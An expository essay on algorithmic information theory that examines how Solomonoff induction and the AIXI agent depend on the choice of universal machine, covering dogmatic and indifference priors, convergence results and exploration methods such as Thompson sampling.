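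Far worse choices are also possible. The generator "a fair coin, except that toss n + 1 is certainly heads" takes only about log₂ n more bits to describe than the fair coin, plus smaller terms. Once n is large enough, a fixed slack excludes all such generators, but a slack of n/100 bits admits them all. Getting within 1% of the best compression therefore guarantees nothing about the accuracy of the next forecast, although a sensible training method may never pick such an odd model.

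### "The shortest program that fits"

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's 2007 overview of AIXI, says that the best predictions are based on the shortest description of the data so far. This is a misleading summary of Solomonoff induction. If "description" means a generator plus the encoded data, the forecasts converge, but the error bound grows from K(μ) to 2^K(μ). If it means a single program that prints the data, the forecasts may not converge when the source is random.

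*Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) analyses the single-program predictor, which replaces M(x) with 2^−Km(x), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Its forecast for the symbol a is 2^−Km(xa) divided by 2^−Km(x). Because program lengths are whole numbers, this ratio is always 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a smaller power of 1/2. It can never converge to 3/8, the correct forecast of heads for a coin that lands heads three times in eight. Rescaling the forecasts to sum to 1 doesn't help, since for two symbols it allows only values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/5 and their complements.

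Vitányi and Li (2000), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, argued that in typical cases the shortest program dominates enough to be used for prediction. Hutter accepts their theorem that the shortest program's forecasts match the true probabilities up to a constant factor, but rejects their conclusion that this program picks out the most likely next symbol. He is right, because a constant factor can reverse the order of two symbols' predicted probabilities.

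When the source is deterministic, the single-program forecasts do converge. Hutter bounds the total weight they give to wrong symbols by a constant times the cube of the shortest program's length, but the constant depends on the universal machine and can be enormous. He constructs a machine on which 64 zeros are a program for "zeros forever". Almost all other 64-bit strings are programs that each print a different number of zeros and then ones. A prefix of 64 ones makes the machine simulate an ordinary universal machine, so ordinary programs become only 64 bits longer.

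Then at each of the first 2^64 − 2 steps of the sequence 000…, some 64-bit program predicts a 1, and the single-program predictor gives 1 as much weight as 0. The probabilities M gives to the wrong symbol add up to only about 44 over all those steps, because at nearly every step a vast number of equally short programs predict another 0.

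## How much depends on the choice of universal machine?

M is harder to mislead than a predictor that relies on one shortest program, because it averages over all programs. But M and K depend on which universal machine runs the programs, and there are infinitely many to choose from. The usual defence is the invariance theorem, which limits how much changing the machine can alter K.

### The invariance theorem

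Let U be a universal machine and V any other machine. The theorem states that there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

Because U is universal, there is a fixed string r, the translator, that makes U run any program placed after it as V would. Let c be the length of r, and let p be the shortest program for x on V, with length K_V(x). Then r followed by p is a program for x on U with length K_V(x) + c, so the shortest program for x on U has length at most K_V(x) + c.

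If V is also universal, the argument works in the other direction, and the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer translator. The same limit applies to the complexities of generators. Every program on V becomes a program on U that is c bits longer, so M_U(x) is at least 2^−c · M_V(x). The total log loss of a predictor that uses U is therefore at most c bits higher than that of one that uses V, on data of any length.

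The theorem requires U to accept V's programs unchanged after the translator. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) describes a machine that can simulate every other machine but needs each program written in unary, as a string of ones whose length is the program's number. A 20-bit program then takes about a million bits, and no constant bounds the difference because it grows with program length.

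The theorem does hold for ordinary programming languages. A string's complexity in Python differs from its complexity in LISP by at most a constant, which may be large but is negligible for long enough strings.

### Translators of 10 bits and 10,000 bits

Suppose that "zeros forever" and "fair coin" each have a 5-bit program on an ordinary machine U. We can build a less convenient machine V from U. If V's input begins with c ones, V runs U on the rest of the input. If a 0 comes sooner, V copies everything after that 0 to its output. V is universal, with a c-bit translator for U, but most of its inputs just behave like a fair coin. For a string x of n bits,

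M_V(x) = (1 − 2^−c) · 2^−n + 2^−c · M_U(x).

The table gives the probability that the next symbol is a 0 after a run of zeros, counting only these two generators.

| Zeros so far | Machine U | V with c = 10 | V with c = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.985 | 0.5005 | 0.5000 |
| 15 | 0.99998 | 0.75 | 0.5000 |
| 25 | 1.0000 | 0.9995 | 0.5000 |
| 10,005 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.75 |
| 10,015 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.9995 |

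On an endless run of zeros, the total loss is 5 bits with U and c + 5 bits with V, so the extra loss reaches the theorem's limit. A 10-bit translator delays learning by about ten symbols. A 10,000-bit translator delays it by about 10,000, which is negligible in a record of ten million symbols. In a record of 1,000 symbols, a guarantee of 10,000 bits is worthless, because guessing with a fair coin loses only 1,000. (An agent such as AIXI may never recover from a bad machine, since its own actions affect what it observes.)

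The translator between two machines can be much longer in one direction than in the other. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller takes an ordinary machine and a string s of a million random bits. He defines a "bad" machine that prints s if its input is 0. If the first bit is 1, it runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input. The probability of s is about 2^−1,000,000 on the ordinary machine and at least 1/2 on the bad one.

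The bad machine's built-in short program for a strange string does little harm to prediction. A predictor that used a machine of this kind would lose at most 1 bit compared with one that used the ordinary machine, because the translator is a single 1. The machine V with c = 10,000 is much worse for prediction, because it makes every ordinary program long.

As Sterkenburg points out, the example also shows that it matters whether we choose the machines or the data first. If we fix two machines and then let the data grow, the difference in complexity per symbol goes to zero. But if we fix the data first, we can choose two machines that make the difference in complexity as large as we like.

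Changing the machine matters more for a predictor that only approximates the mixture. Li and Teng consider an approximation trained on data from the mixture for one machine and tested on data from the mixture for another. If complexities on the two machines differ by at most c bits, a generator's rescaled weight can change by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10 and about 10^60 for c = 100. The guarantee on the average error keeps the same form, but its constants can grow exponentially with c.

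### Why the predictions need not converge

Two versions of M stay within a constant factor of each other on every string, however long. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, stress how strong this is by comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 51% of the time. The probabilities that the two coins give to a run of heads differ by a factor of 1.02 per toss. After 1,000 heads the factor is about 400 million, and it grows without limit as the run continues.

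Even so, the individual forecasts can differ forever. Suppose one predictor gives the symbols that occur the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, …, and another gives them 0.6, 5/12, 0.6, 5/12, …. Since 0.6 × 5/12 = 0.25, the probabilities they give to the whole sequence so far are equal after every second symbol and differ by a factor of 1.2 in between. Their total losses never differ by more than 0.27 bits, but their forecasts differ by more than 8 percentage points at every step. The constant factor limits only the accumulated difference, in which differences in opposite directions can cancel.

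Sterkenburg reports that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other. If a computable generator produces the data, the probability of getting such a sequence is zero, because both versions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The exceptions can include sequences that look typical of their generator. A sequence is Martin-Löf random if it passes every test of typicality that an algorithm can carry out. In *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Loef Random Sequences* (2007), Hutter and Andrej Muchnik constructed a Martin-Löf random sequence and a universal semimeasure whose predictions on it do not converge to the true probabilities. They also found a non-universal semimeasure whose predictions converge on all Martin-Löf random sequences, but left open whether any universal semimeasure does the same.

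McQueen and Müller, who discuss a theory of physics based on M, respond to machine-dependence by accepting only predictions that hold for every universal machine. They add that the machine must stay fixed as the data grow. This policy is consistent, but it rules out most of the predictions a forecaster wants. For example, the probability of another 1 tends to 1 on every machine during an endless run of ones, but its value after the first twenty depends on the machine, so the policy gives no figure for it.

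### The search for a natural machine

Most people would agree that Müller's bad machine is less natural than the ordinary one. If we could make this judgement precise, we could use the most natural machine, or average over all machines and give the natural ones more weight. In 2009, Hutter listed identifying natural Turing machines as one of the field's open problems.

Müller proposed that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. The bad machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the bad one. He turns this idea into a random walk among machines. A universal machine that has read one bit of input treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so each bit is a step from one machine to another. At least one of the two possible steps leads to another universal machine. The walk takes that step, or either one with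 equal probability if both do. If the walk spent a definite long-run share of its time at each machine, that share could serve as the machine's weight, and machines that are easy to imitate would get more weight.

Müller proves that no such shares exist. He constructs a sequence of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which Mᵢ reads i bits. If all of them are 0, it becomes an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of leaving the sequence at stage i is 2^−i, so the chance of never leaving is

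(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at M₁ has at least a 29% chance of never returning. The chance of finding the walk at any particular machine therefore tends to zero. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus, because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

The walk does have long-run shares on some smaller classes of machines. For example, we can choose a string u and a universal machine U, and admit only machines that restart as U whenever u appears in their input. The shares then depend on u and U, so we still have to make an arbitrary choice.

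A second proof suggests that the difficulty is more general. Any reversible computable relabelling of strings, such as swapping all zeros and ones, can be applied to the outputs of every machine. The relabelled machines imitate each other exactly as the originals did, so the walk must give a string and its relabelled version the same probability. But relabellings can turn any string into infinitely many others, which can't all have the same positive probability, so every string would have probability zero.

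Müller interprets relabelling as a change in how we describe the world. Two physicists who encode the state of a gas as a string might list the particles' positions and velocities in different orders, and neither encoding is the correct one. He concludes that every attempt to remove machine-dependence must fail. His proof supports this only for methods that treat all relabellings alike. A method could favour some relabellings, for instance by counting the rules in a machine's table, but the choice of that notation would need to be justified.

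Averaging over machines does not avoid the choice either. By Young's equivalence result, the average is itself the M of some universal machine, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing that machine.

A more modest proposal is to agree on a reference machine and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* comes close to this by suggesting a "Schelling point" machine, one that people would settle on because it stands out. People could still write programs in their preferred language by treating its interpreter as background knowledge. The paper also proposes choosing the reference machine so that the machines used in its proofs have short interpreters, which keeps the constants in its theorems small.

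This rule would work as a convention. If every translator is at most 50 bits long, no two people who accept the reference can differ by more than 100 bits in total loss. But the rule can't justify the choice of reference. Imitating Müller's bad machine on the ordinary machine takes a million bits, and so does the reverse, so the rule excludes whichever of the two isn't the reference.

### Does the prior formalise Occam's razor?

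Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Solomonoff appealed to it in 1964, and Hutter presents the weights 2^−K(ν) as a formal version of it. If the weights were a formal version of Occam's razor, the prior would have a justification beyond the convenience of its error bounds.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) explains one obstacle, machine-dependence, with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" predicts that the next one will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue. The first law seems simpler to us because our language has a basic word for green. Similarly, some universal machines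 have a shorter program for "ten zeros, then ones forever" than for "zeros forever", so after ten zeros, a prior based on such a machine can make a 1 more likely than a 0.

Sterkenburg makes a different objection in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) and repeats it in his 2026 chapter. The proof that M's predictions converge uses only dominance, so it holds whether or not simple generators have the larger weights. He concludes that dominance is what makes M a good predictor, and that "it is not clear what Occam's razor adds". On his view, the prior expresses an inductive assumption about which sources are possible and, once we choose a machine, which are likely.

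He adds that every predictor favours simplicity in some sense. Any probability distribution p corresponds to a code in which x takes about −log₂ p(x) bits, so the data to which a predictor assigns high probability are the data its code makes short. A predictor that assigns high probability to ones after ten zeros has a code that compresses that sequence well. Saying that a predictor favours simple data is therefore uninformative until we specify the code.

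Sterkenburg proved that replacing the fair coin that generates the input tape with a biased coin, or with any other computable source that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability, doesn't change the class of distributions.

The proof moves each machine's weight to different input strings. Suppose a machine has the header 01, which a fair coin produces with probability 1/4. If the coin instead lands on 0 nine times in ten, we can give the machine other headers whose total probability is 1/4. Fourteen zeros have probability 0.229, and longer strings can supply the remaining 0.021. We can do this for every machine because the weights add up to at most 1. The bits after the header are biased too, so we also replace each machine with one that produces the original output distribution from biased bits. The new universal machine then has the same M with biased input as the old one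 with fair input.

The restriction on sources is necessary because the construction has to divide probability into arbitrarily small pieces. If a source has probability 1/2 of printing only zeros, that probability belongs to a single sequence, and no header can divide it.

On the new machine, a 14-bit header has nearly the weight that a 2-bit header had on the old one. The link between length and weight therefore depends on describing M with a fair coin, and other descriptions of M are equally accurate. A defender can correctly answer that every M favours short programs on some machine, because the description with the fair coin is always available. But this leaves open which machine, which is the subject of Goodman's puzzle.

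Sterkenburg also disputes Hutter's claim that the weights 2^−K are optimal. Every universal mixture includes the 2^−K mixture as one of its components. If that component has weight 1/1,000, we can divide its weight among the generators, and each generator ν then has a weight of at least 2^−K(ν)/1,000. We can therefore write every universal mixture with weights that are optimal up to a constant, and Sterkenburg calls the optimality "meaningless". That word is too strong if the size of the constant matters. A factor of 1,000 adds about 10 bits to the error bound, whereas a factor of 2^10,000 adds 10,000 bits.

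Hutter's optimality theorem also provides the best defense of Occam's razor. Any prior that an algorithm can approximate from below exceeds 2^−K by at most a constant factor, so over the whole infinite list of generators it must favor simplicity, giving very complex generators very little weight. But the constant is large enough to permit almost any ranking of the short hypotheses, including "grue" above "green". The theorem therefore doesn't help with the normal use of Occam's razor, which is choosing between a few short hypotheses.

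### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that the standard replies to the two best-known problems with Solomonoff induction conflict with each other. The first problem is that M depends on the machine, and defenders reply that the predictions from different machines converge as data accumulate. The second is that no algorithm computes M, and defenders reply that computable methods can approximate it, for example by limiting how long each program may run.

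The convergence reply rests on a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. Suppose two priors agree about which events have probability zero. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event tends to zero as both learn the same data. Any two versions of M meet the condition, because each is at least a fixed fraction of the other. (Neth first rescales them into ordinary probability measures.)

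Two computable approximations to Solomonoff's prior need not agree to within a constant factor. For any computable prior p, Putnam's construction gives a computable sequence in which every symbol after the first had a probability of 1/2 or less under p, given the symbols before it. The whole infinite sequence therefore has probability zero under p. A different approximation p′ may well give that sequence a positive probability, though p′ also has a sequence of its own to which it gives probability zero.

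Neth's example compares the fair coin with a prior that gives probability 1 to the sequence 000…, which is Putnam's sequence for the fair coin if we break ties in favour of 0. However many zeros appear, the fair coin gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and gives "every future symbol is 0" a probability of zero, while the other prior gives both a probability of 1. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises the example. If a prior p gives a positive probability to some event that another prior p′ gives probability zero, then p also gives a positive probability to the two priors moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

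The two approximations might use different universal machines, or the same machine with different methods of limiting the search. Even a perfect argument for one natural machine would therefore leave open how to limit the search.

Neth considers the objection that the approximation is just a tool for reporting the probabilities of someone whose real prior is M. He answers that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is doubtful that anyone could have M as a prior. The objection is also weak because we can use 3.14 in place of π only by knowing how large the error is, but no algorithm can bound the error in approximating M's forecasts.

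Another possible answer is to follow a schedule that allots more computing time to each new symbol, so that the approximation keeps improving. This fails if the schedule is computable, because the schedule and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. Sterkenburg points out that if the schedule is not computable, the forecaster has no procedure to follow.

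A better answer is to limit the loss from a bad choice, without requiring convergence. A forecaster who can't decide between two computable approximations can average them with weight 1/2 each and lose at most 1 bit more than the better of the two on any data. With 1,024 equally weighted approximations, the limit is 10 bits. Not knowing which of the known approximations is best therefore adds little loss, but averaging doesn't help with patterns that all of them miss.

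Restricting the generators to those that produce their first n symbols within a fixed time limit, such as n² steps, also preserves convergence. A computable mixture can include all of these generators. Any two mixtures of them with positive weights assign probability zero to the same events, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies and the choice of weights matters less and less. Putnam's sequence still exists for each mixture, but computing it takes longer than the limit allows.

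Neth anticipates such answers and objects that they assume more than computability, whereas Solomonoff induction was supposed to detect every computable pattern. The objection is correct, and it refutes the claim that a usable method could be universal. The loss of universality seems acceptable for practical forecasting, because a forecaster who has to answer in time can't use a pattern that takes too long to compute.

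## Why does the prior matter more for AIXI than for a predictor?

Two predictors that use different universal machines differ in total log loss by at most the length of a translator between the machines. AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Its prior influences its actions, and its actions determine which data it sees, so the data may never correct a mistake in the prior.

### AIXI's decision rule

An agent and its environment interact in cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime of m cycles. AIXI chooses its actions as follows.

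1. Programs. An environment program reads the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each. It has to print eₖ before it reads aₖ₊₁, so no percept can depend on a later action.
2. Weights. The prior probability of the percepts e₁…eₖ, given the actions a₁…aₖ, is

 ξ(e₁…eₖ | a₁…aₖ) = sum of 2^−(length of p), over all programs p that print e₁…eₖ when they read a₁…aₖ.

 This is the universal distribution M with the actions as an extra input. Programs that contradict the history drop out of the sum.
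3. Planning. AIXI considers every possible future and takes the action

 aₖ = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

In the last formula, the argmax and each max range over the agent's possible next actions, and each Σ ranges over the percepts that might follow. The maxima appear because the agent will also choose its later actions well, using whatever it has learned by then.

Many versions of AIXI replace the fixed lifetime with discounting, so that later rewards count for less. If each reward counts for 1% less than the one before, the next 459 cycles carry 99% of the total weight. The number of cycles that carry nearly all the weight is the agent's effective horizon.

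### Two actions and three environments

Suppose a toy machine has only three environment programs, and the agent can go left or right. Each program gives a fixed reward for each action.

| Program | Weight | Reward for left | Reward for right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0 | 1 |

With one cycle to live, AIXI compares 0.6 × (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.45 for left with 1/4 + 1/8 = 0.375 for right, and goes left. (The weights add up to 7/8, but rescaling them wouldn't change the comparison.)

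With two cycles left, AIXI also considers what the first action will reveal. If it goes left and receives 0.6, programs 0 and 10 remain, and left is again the better choice. If it receives 0, only program 110 remains, and it should go right next. The total for left is 0.45 + 0.45 + 0.125 = 1.025. If it goes right and receives 0, only program 0 remains, so it goes left next for a reward of 0.6. If it receives 1, it goes right again. The total for right is 0.375 + 0.3 + 0.375 = 1.05, so AIXI goes right. It gives up some expected reward in the first cycle for information it can use in the second. AIXI therefore explores without a separate rule for it, but only as much as its prior makes worthwhile.

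Now suppose that another machine makes programs 10 and 110 ten bits longer, which reduces their weights to 1/4,096 and 1/8,192. The true environment is program 10, and the agent runs for 3,000 cycles. If program 0 were true, trying right would reduce the reward by 0.6, which contributes −0.3 to the weighted total. If program 10 were true, trying right would add 0.4 in each of the 3,000 cycles, which contributes only 0.293. Program 110 adds almost nothing. AIXI therefore goes left in all 3,000 cycles and receives a total reward of 1,800, when it could have received 3,000.

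Going left never corrects this, because programs 0 and 10 both predict a reward of 0.6 for it. Their weights stay in the ratio 2,048 to 1 however often the agent goes left. Each extra bit in program 10's length roughly doubles how long the agent must live for trying right to be worthwhile, and an agent with a fixed effective horizon might never try it. The same ten bits would add at most 10 bits to a predictor's total log loss.

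### The agent learns about what it does

The forecasts of AIXI's mixture converge under any fixed policy, which is a rule that chooses an action after every possible history. The dominance argument still applies because the mixture takes the actions as given and predicts only the percepts. A policy's value is its expected future reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves that while an agent follows a policy, its estimate of that policy's value also converges to the true value with probability 1. The same holds if the agent replaces the mixture with the single model that MDL selects.

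This is on-policy learning, which doesn't cover the value of other policies, even though they may be much better. In the example, AIXI perfectly predicts the result of going left but is wrong about going right.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* gives two examples showing that K(μ) alone cannot usefully bound the reward an agent loses. In one, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. Two equally simple environments differ only in which action leads where, so any first action loses all later reward in one of them. A predictor in a similar position would get one symbol wrong and then know which source it faced.

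In the other example, one action out of about a million is correct and all the others earn nothing. Describing the environment takes about 20 bits, but an agent may need a million attempts to find the right action. A predictor would make at most about 20 errors because it sees the correct symbol after each wrong guess, whereas the agent learns only that the action it tried was wrong. The agent's number of errors can therefore be of order 2^K(μ) instead of K(μ).

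These difficulties affect every agent, whatever its prior. Hutter still expected AIXI to be "universally optimal", and wrote that it "(slightly)" depends on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later proved that the dependence can be extreme by constructing universal machines on which AIXI behaves arbitrarily badly.

### The indifference prior

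The indifference prior makes all policies equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles. With two actions, 0 and 1, the prior can be built from an ordinary universal machine U by defining a new machine U′ that first reads m extra bits, one for each cycle. If a cycle's bit is 1, U′ swaps the two actions before passing the agent's choice to U. If the bit is 0, it passes the choice on unchanged.

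Every environment program for U now has 2^m equally long versions on U′, one for each pattern of swaps. In any cycle, half the weight belongs to versions that swap the actions, so both actions have the same expected result and AIXI's choice depends entirely on how it breaks ties. In the toy example with one cycle to live, each action would score (0.45 + 0.375)/2 = 0.4125. Experience doesn't help, because the bits are independent and earlier cycles give no information about the current swap.

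This machine is bad for predictors too, because it makes every program more than m bits long. The construction also has to match the agent's lifetime, so the theorem no longer applies if we keep U′ and let the agent live longer.

### The dogmatic prior

The dogmatic prior can mislead an agent forever. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always go left", and a small number ε, such as 0.01. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture over environments. Leike and Hutter define a new environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. From the first departure on, it pays a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

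ξ′ = (1/2)·ν + (ε/2)·ξ.

An algorithm can approximate ν from below because it can approximate ξ from below and compute π. So ν is a legitimate environment, and ξ′ is a universal mixture because it contains ξ.

Now let h be any history in which the agent has followed π. By construction, ν(h) = ξ(h), so Bayes' rule gives ν the share

(1/2)·ν(h) / ((1/2)·ν(h) + (ε/2)·ξ(h)) = 1/(1 + ε).

The history cancels. With ε = 0.01, the share of ν is 99.01% before any data and still 99.01% after a million cycles.

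If the agent departs from π, it earns nothing under ν and at most the maximum value of 1 under ξ, which has weight ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, departing is therefore worth at most 0.0099. Following π is worth the same under ν and ξ, so AIXI follows π as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so.

The same change of prior has little effect on prediction. For any sequence of actions, ξ′ assigns the percepts at least ε/2 times the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss exceeds that of ξ by at most log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. While the agent follows π, the two priors give identical forecasts. They differ only in what they predict would happen if the agent deviated from π, and an agent that follows π doesn't test those predictions.

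Suppose an agent predicts the bits of a sequence and earns a reward of 1 for each correct guess. If the policy π gets exactly every third bit right, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for π also gets a third of them right, whereas random guessing would get half. If the agent instead faces a row of slot machines, a suitable prior can make AIXI keep playing any given machine that pays something.

AIXI does learn to predict the sequence if it cares only about the next reward. The threat of hell applies to that reward too, but the agent eventually learns when the guess that π prescribes will be wrong. Obeying π in that cycle then has an expected reward close to zero, so AIXI disobeys and receives a reward, which refutes ν. Leike and Hutter give a less exact explanation, that the agent is too short-sighted for the threat to work.

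Leike extends the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain their own mixture by pairing each environment with a copy that penalizes any departure from π. The problem therefore affects Bayesian agents in general, not just AIXI, when their environments allow irreversible mistakes.

### The Gödel prior

Leike adds a third construction, aimed at AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. AIXItl considers programs that output both actions and estimates of their expected reward. It uses a program only after finding a formal proof that the program never overestimates this reward.

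For the Gödel prior, Leike changes the universal machine so that it also searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. If the machine found one, it would output an impossible value, and every program's statement about its reward would be false. If the axioms are consistent, it never finds one, so it computes exactly what the old machine did and the prior probabilities are the same.

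But a proof that some program never overstates its reward would now prove that the search never succeeds, and hence that arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. AIXItl therefore approves no programs, no matter how much time it has or how long the proofs can be. This happens because AIXItl relies on proofs, so a method that approximates AIXI's expected rewards directly would be unaffected.

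### How far away are the bad machines?

The rule considered in the previous section accepts only universal machines with short translators to and from an agreed reference machine. Leike gives upper bounds, in bits, on the lengths of these translators for the three constructions.

| Prior | To run the bad machine on the ordinary one | To run the ordinary machine on the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
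| Dogmatic | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |
| Gödel | K(U) + K(Peano arithmetic) + constant | 0 |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes the ordinary machine simulate itself.

The rule excludes the indifference prior for long lifetimes, because a lifetime of a million cycles would require a million-bit translator. It doesn't clearly exclude the dogmatic prior. With ε = 1/1,000, a 10-bit prefix is enough for the dogmatic machine to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the translator's length includes K(π), which is small if π is a simple policy such as "do nothing", and the remaining terms needn't be large either. A limit on translator length strict enough to exclude this machine might also exclude many harmless ones.

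A principle of impartiality doesn't settle which prior to use either. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) derive the prior from four principles, including indifference between 0 and 1 at each bit of a program. But indifference fixes the weights only after someone has chosen a machine, and on the dogmatic machine it yields the dogmatic prior.

These constructions show that a universal prior can be dogmatic, but not that an ordinary programming language would give AIXI such a prior.

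### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose another policy dominates π. Then the two choose different actions after some history, and the class contains an environment that reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, which contradicts the assumption. Pareto optimality therefore doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

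A stronger criterion averages over environments. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of a policy π by

Υ(π) = sum over all environments ν of w(ν) · (value of π in ν).

This sum equals the value of π in the mixture with weights w. AIXI maximises that value, so it gets the highest possible score if the measure uses the same prior as AIXI. If the priors differ, AIXI can score almost as low as any policy can.

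The proof begins with the policy that minimises expected reward. A computable policy can store enough of the minimiser's early actions to score almost as badly, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. The dogmatic prior for that computable policy then makes AIXI imitate it. We can use the same method to choose a measure on which "do nothing" scores within ε of the maximum.

The measure can also be uninformative. If 99.9% of the prior weight goes to an environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell, every deterministic policy scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, so the score depends almost entirely on that action.

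Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence", which seems right. AIXI still maximises expected reward under its own prior, but so does the dogmatic AIXI.

### Why a good prior is not enough

Avoiding unnatural machines does not solve the problem. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that, for every prior that gives positive weight to all computable environments, AIXI fails to become optimal in some of them. Leike gives a version of the proof.

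In an example environment μ, a safe action always gives a reward of 1/2, and a risky action starts a sequence of zero rewards that lasts for almost the agent's whole effective horizon. The best policy is to always take the safe action.

1. Suppose AIXI took the risky action infinitely often. By on-policy learning, its estimate of its own future reward at those moments would tend to zero, because it would come to expect the zeros.
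2. But μ is deterministic and always fits the data, so its weight never falls below its prior weight w(μ). The safe action would earn 1/2 in μ, so AIXI can always expect at least w(μ)/2 from choosing it.
3. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it can't keep choosing an action that is worth less than this. At some time it takes the risky action for the last time.
4. Now consider an environment that is identical to μ until after that time, and in which the risky action then begins to lead to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI has seen the same data as in μ, so it never finds out. It earns 1/2 per cycle when it could earn nearly 1.

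Orseau calls this the "good enough" effect. The agent eventually stops exploring because it expects more exploration to reduce its total reward, and the environment may change after that. A better machine can change when AIXI stops exploring and which environments it gets wrong, but it can't eliminate the failures.

### Adding exploration

AIXI's own rule does work in some restricted classes of environments. Hutter proved that a Bayesian agent becomes optimal if a single sequence of policies approaches the best possible value in every environment in its class, whatever has happened before. This covers finite environments in which the agent can always return to any state, provided that its effective horizon keeps growing, because a temporary search then takes up a vanishing share of the horizon. If the horizon stays bounded, a dogmatic prior can trap the agent even in these environments. The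 guarantee also requires the agent's mixture to contain only environments of this kind, so it doesn't apply to AIXI's full class.

For wider classes, researchers have changed the decision rule. An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable environment it still considers possible were the true one. A dogmatic threat doesn't deter it, because some other environment in its class rewards departing from π. Sunehag and Hutter proved in 2012 that such agents become optimal in any finite class of environments, and in some infinite ones.

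A knowledge-seeking agent ignores rewards and chooses the actions that it expects to tell it most about which environment is true. It learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI may never learn to do. If it instead sought percepts it couldn't predict, it would watch coin tosses forever. With an unlimited lifetime, the information it expects to gain may be infinite, because universal priors have infinite entropy, so it needs a finite horizon or discounting.

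BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, combines this agent with AIXI. Before each action, it calculates the most information it could expect to gain within its effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise it acts like AIXI for one cycle. The threshold falls slowly towards zero, so exploration never stops permanently while there is something left to learn. The gap between the best possible value and the value BayesExp achieves, averaged over time, tends to zero in every environment in the class. This holds for any universal prior, provided the effective horizon grows more slowly than the time elapsed. If it doesn't, a single period of exploration could take up a fixed share of the agent's time so far.

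Thompson sampling is a simpler method. The agent draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best policy for that environment over an effective horizon, and then draws again. Suppose 99% of the weight belongs to environments that punish any departure from π. About one draw in a hundred picks an environment without this threat, and the agent may then depart from π. If no punishment follows, the environments that predicted one lose all their weight. Leike proves that the expected gap between the optimal value and the value the agent achieves tends to zero in every environment in a countable class, with no condition on the discounting. Large mistakes may still happen infinitely often, but they become increasingly rare.

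This exploration can lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. One is known to pay 0.99 per cycle, one of the other 100 pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Over 100 cycles, a Bayesian agent stays with the machine that pays 0.99 and loses 1 compared with always playing the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines on average before finding the best one, and loses about 50.

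Exploration also doesn't protect an agent from mistakes it can't undo. Leike calls an environment recoverable if the lasting loss from earlier bad actions tends to zero once the agent starts acting well. In such environments, and with suitable discounting, Thompson sampling's average loss per cycle relative to following the best policy from the start tends to zero. Discounting at a fixed rate makes recoverability a very demanding condition, because the effective horizon never grows, so the agent never gets more time to recover. A slower discount, with weights proportional to e^(−√t)/√t, meets the requirements better.

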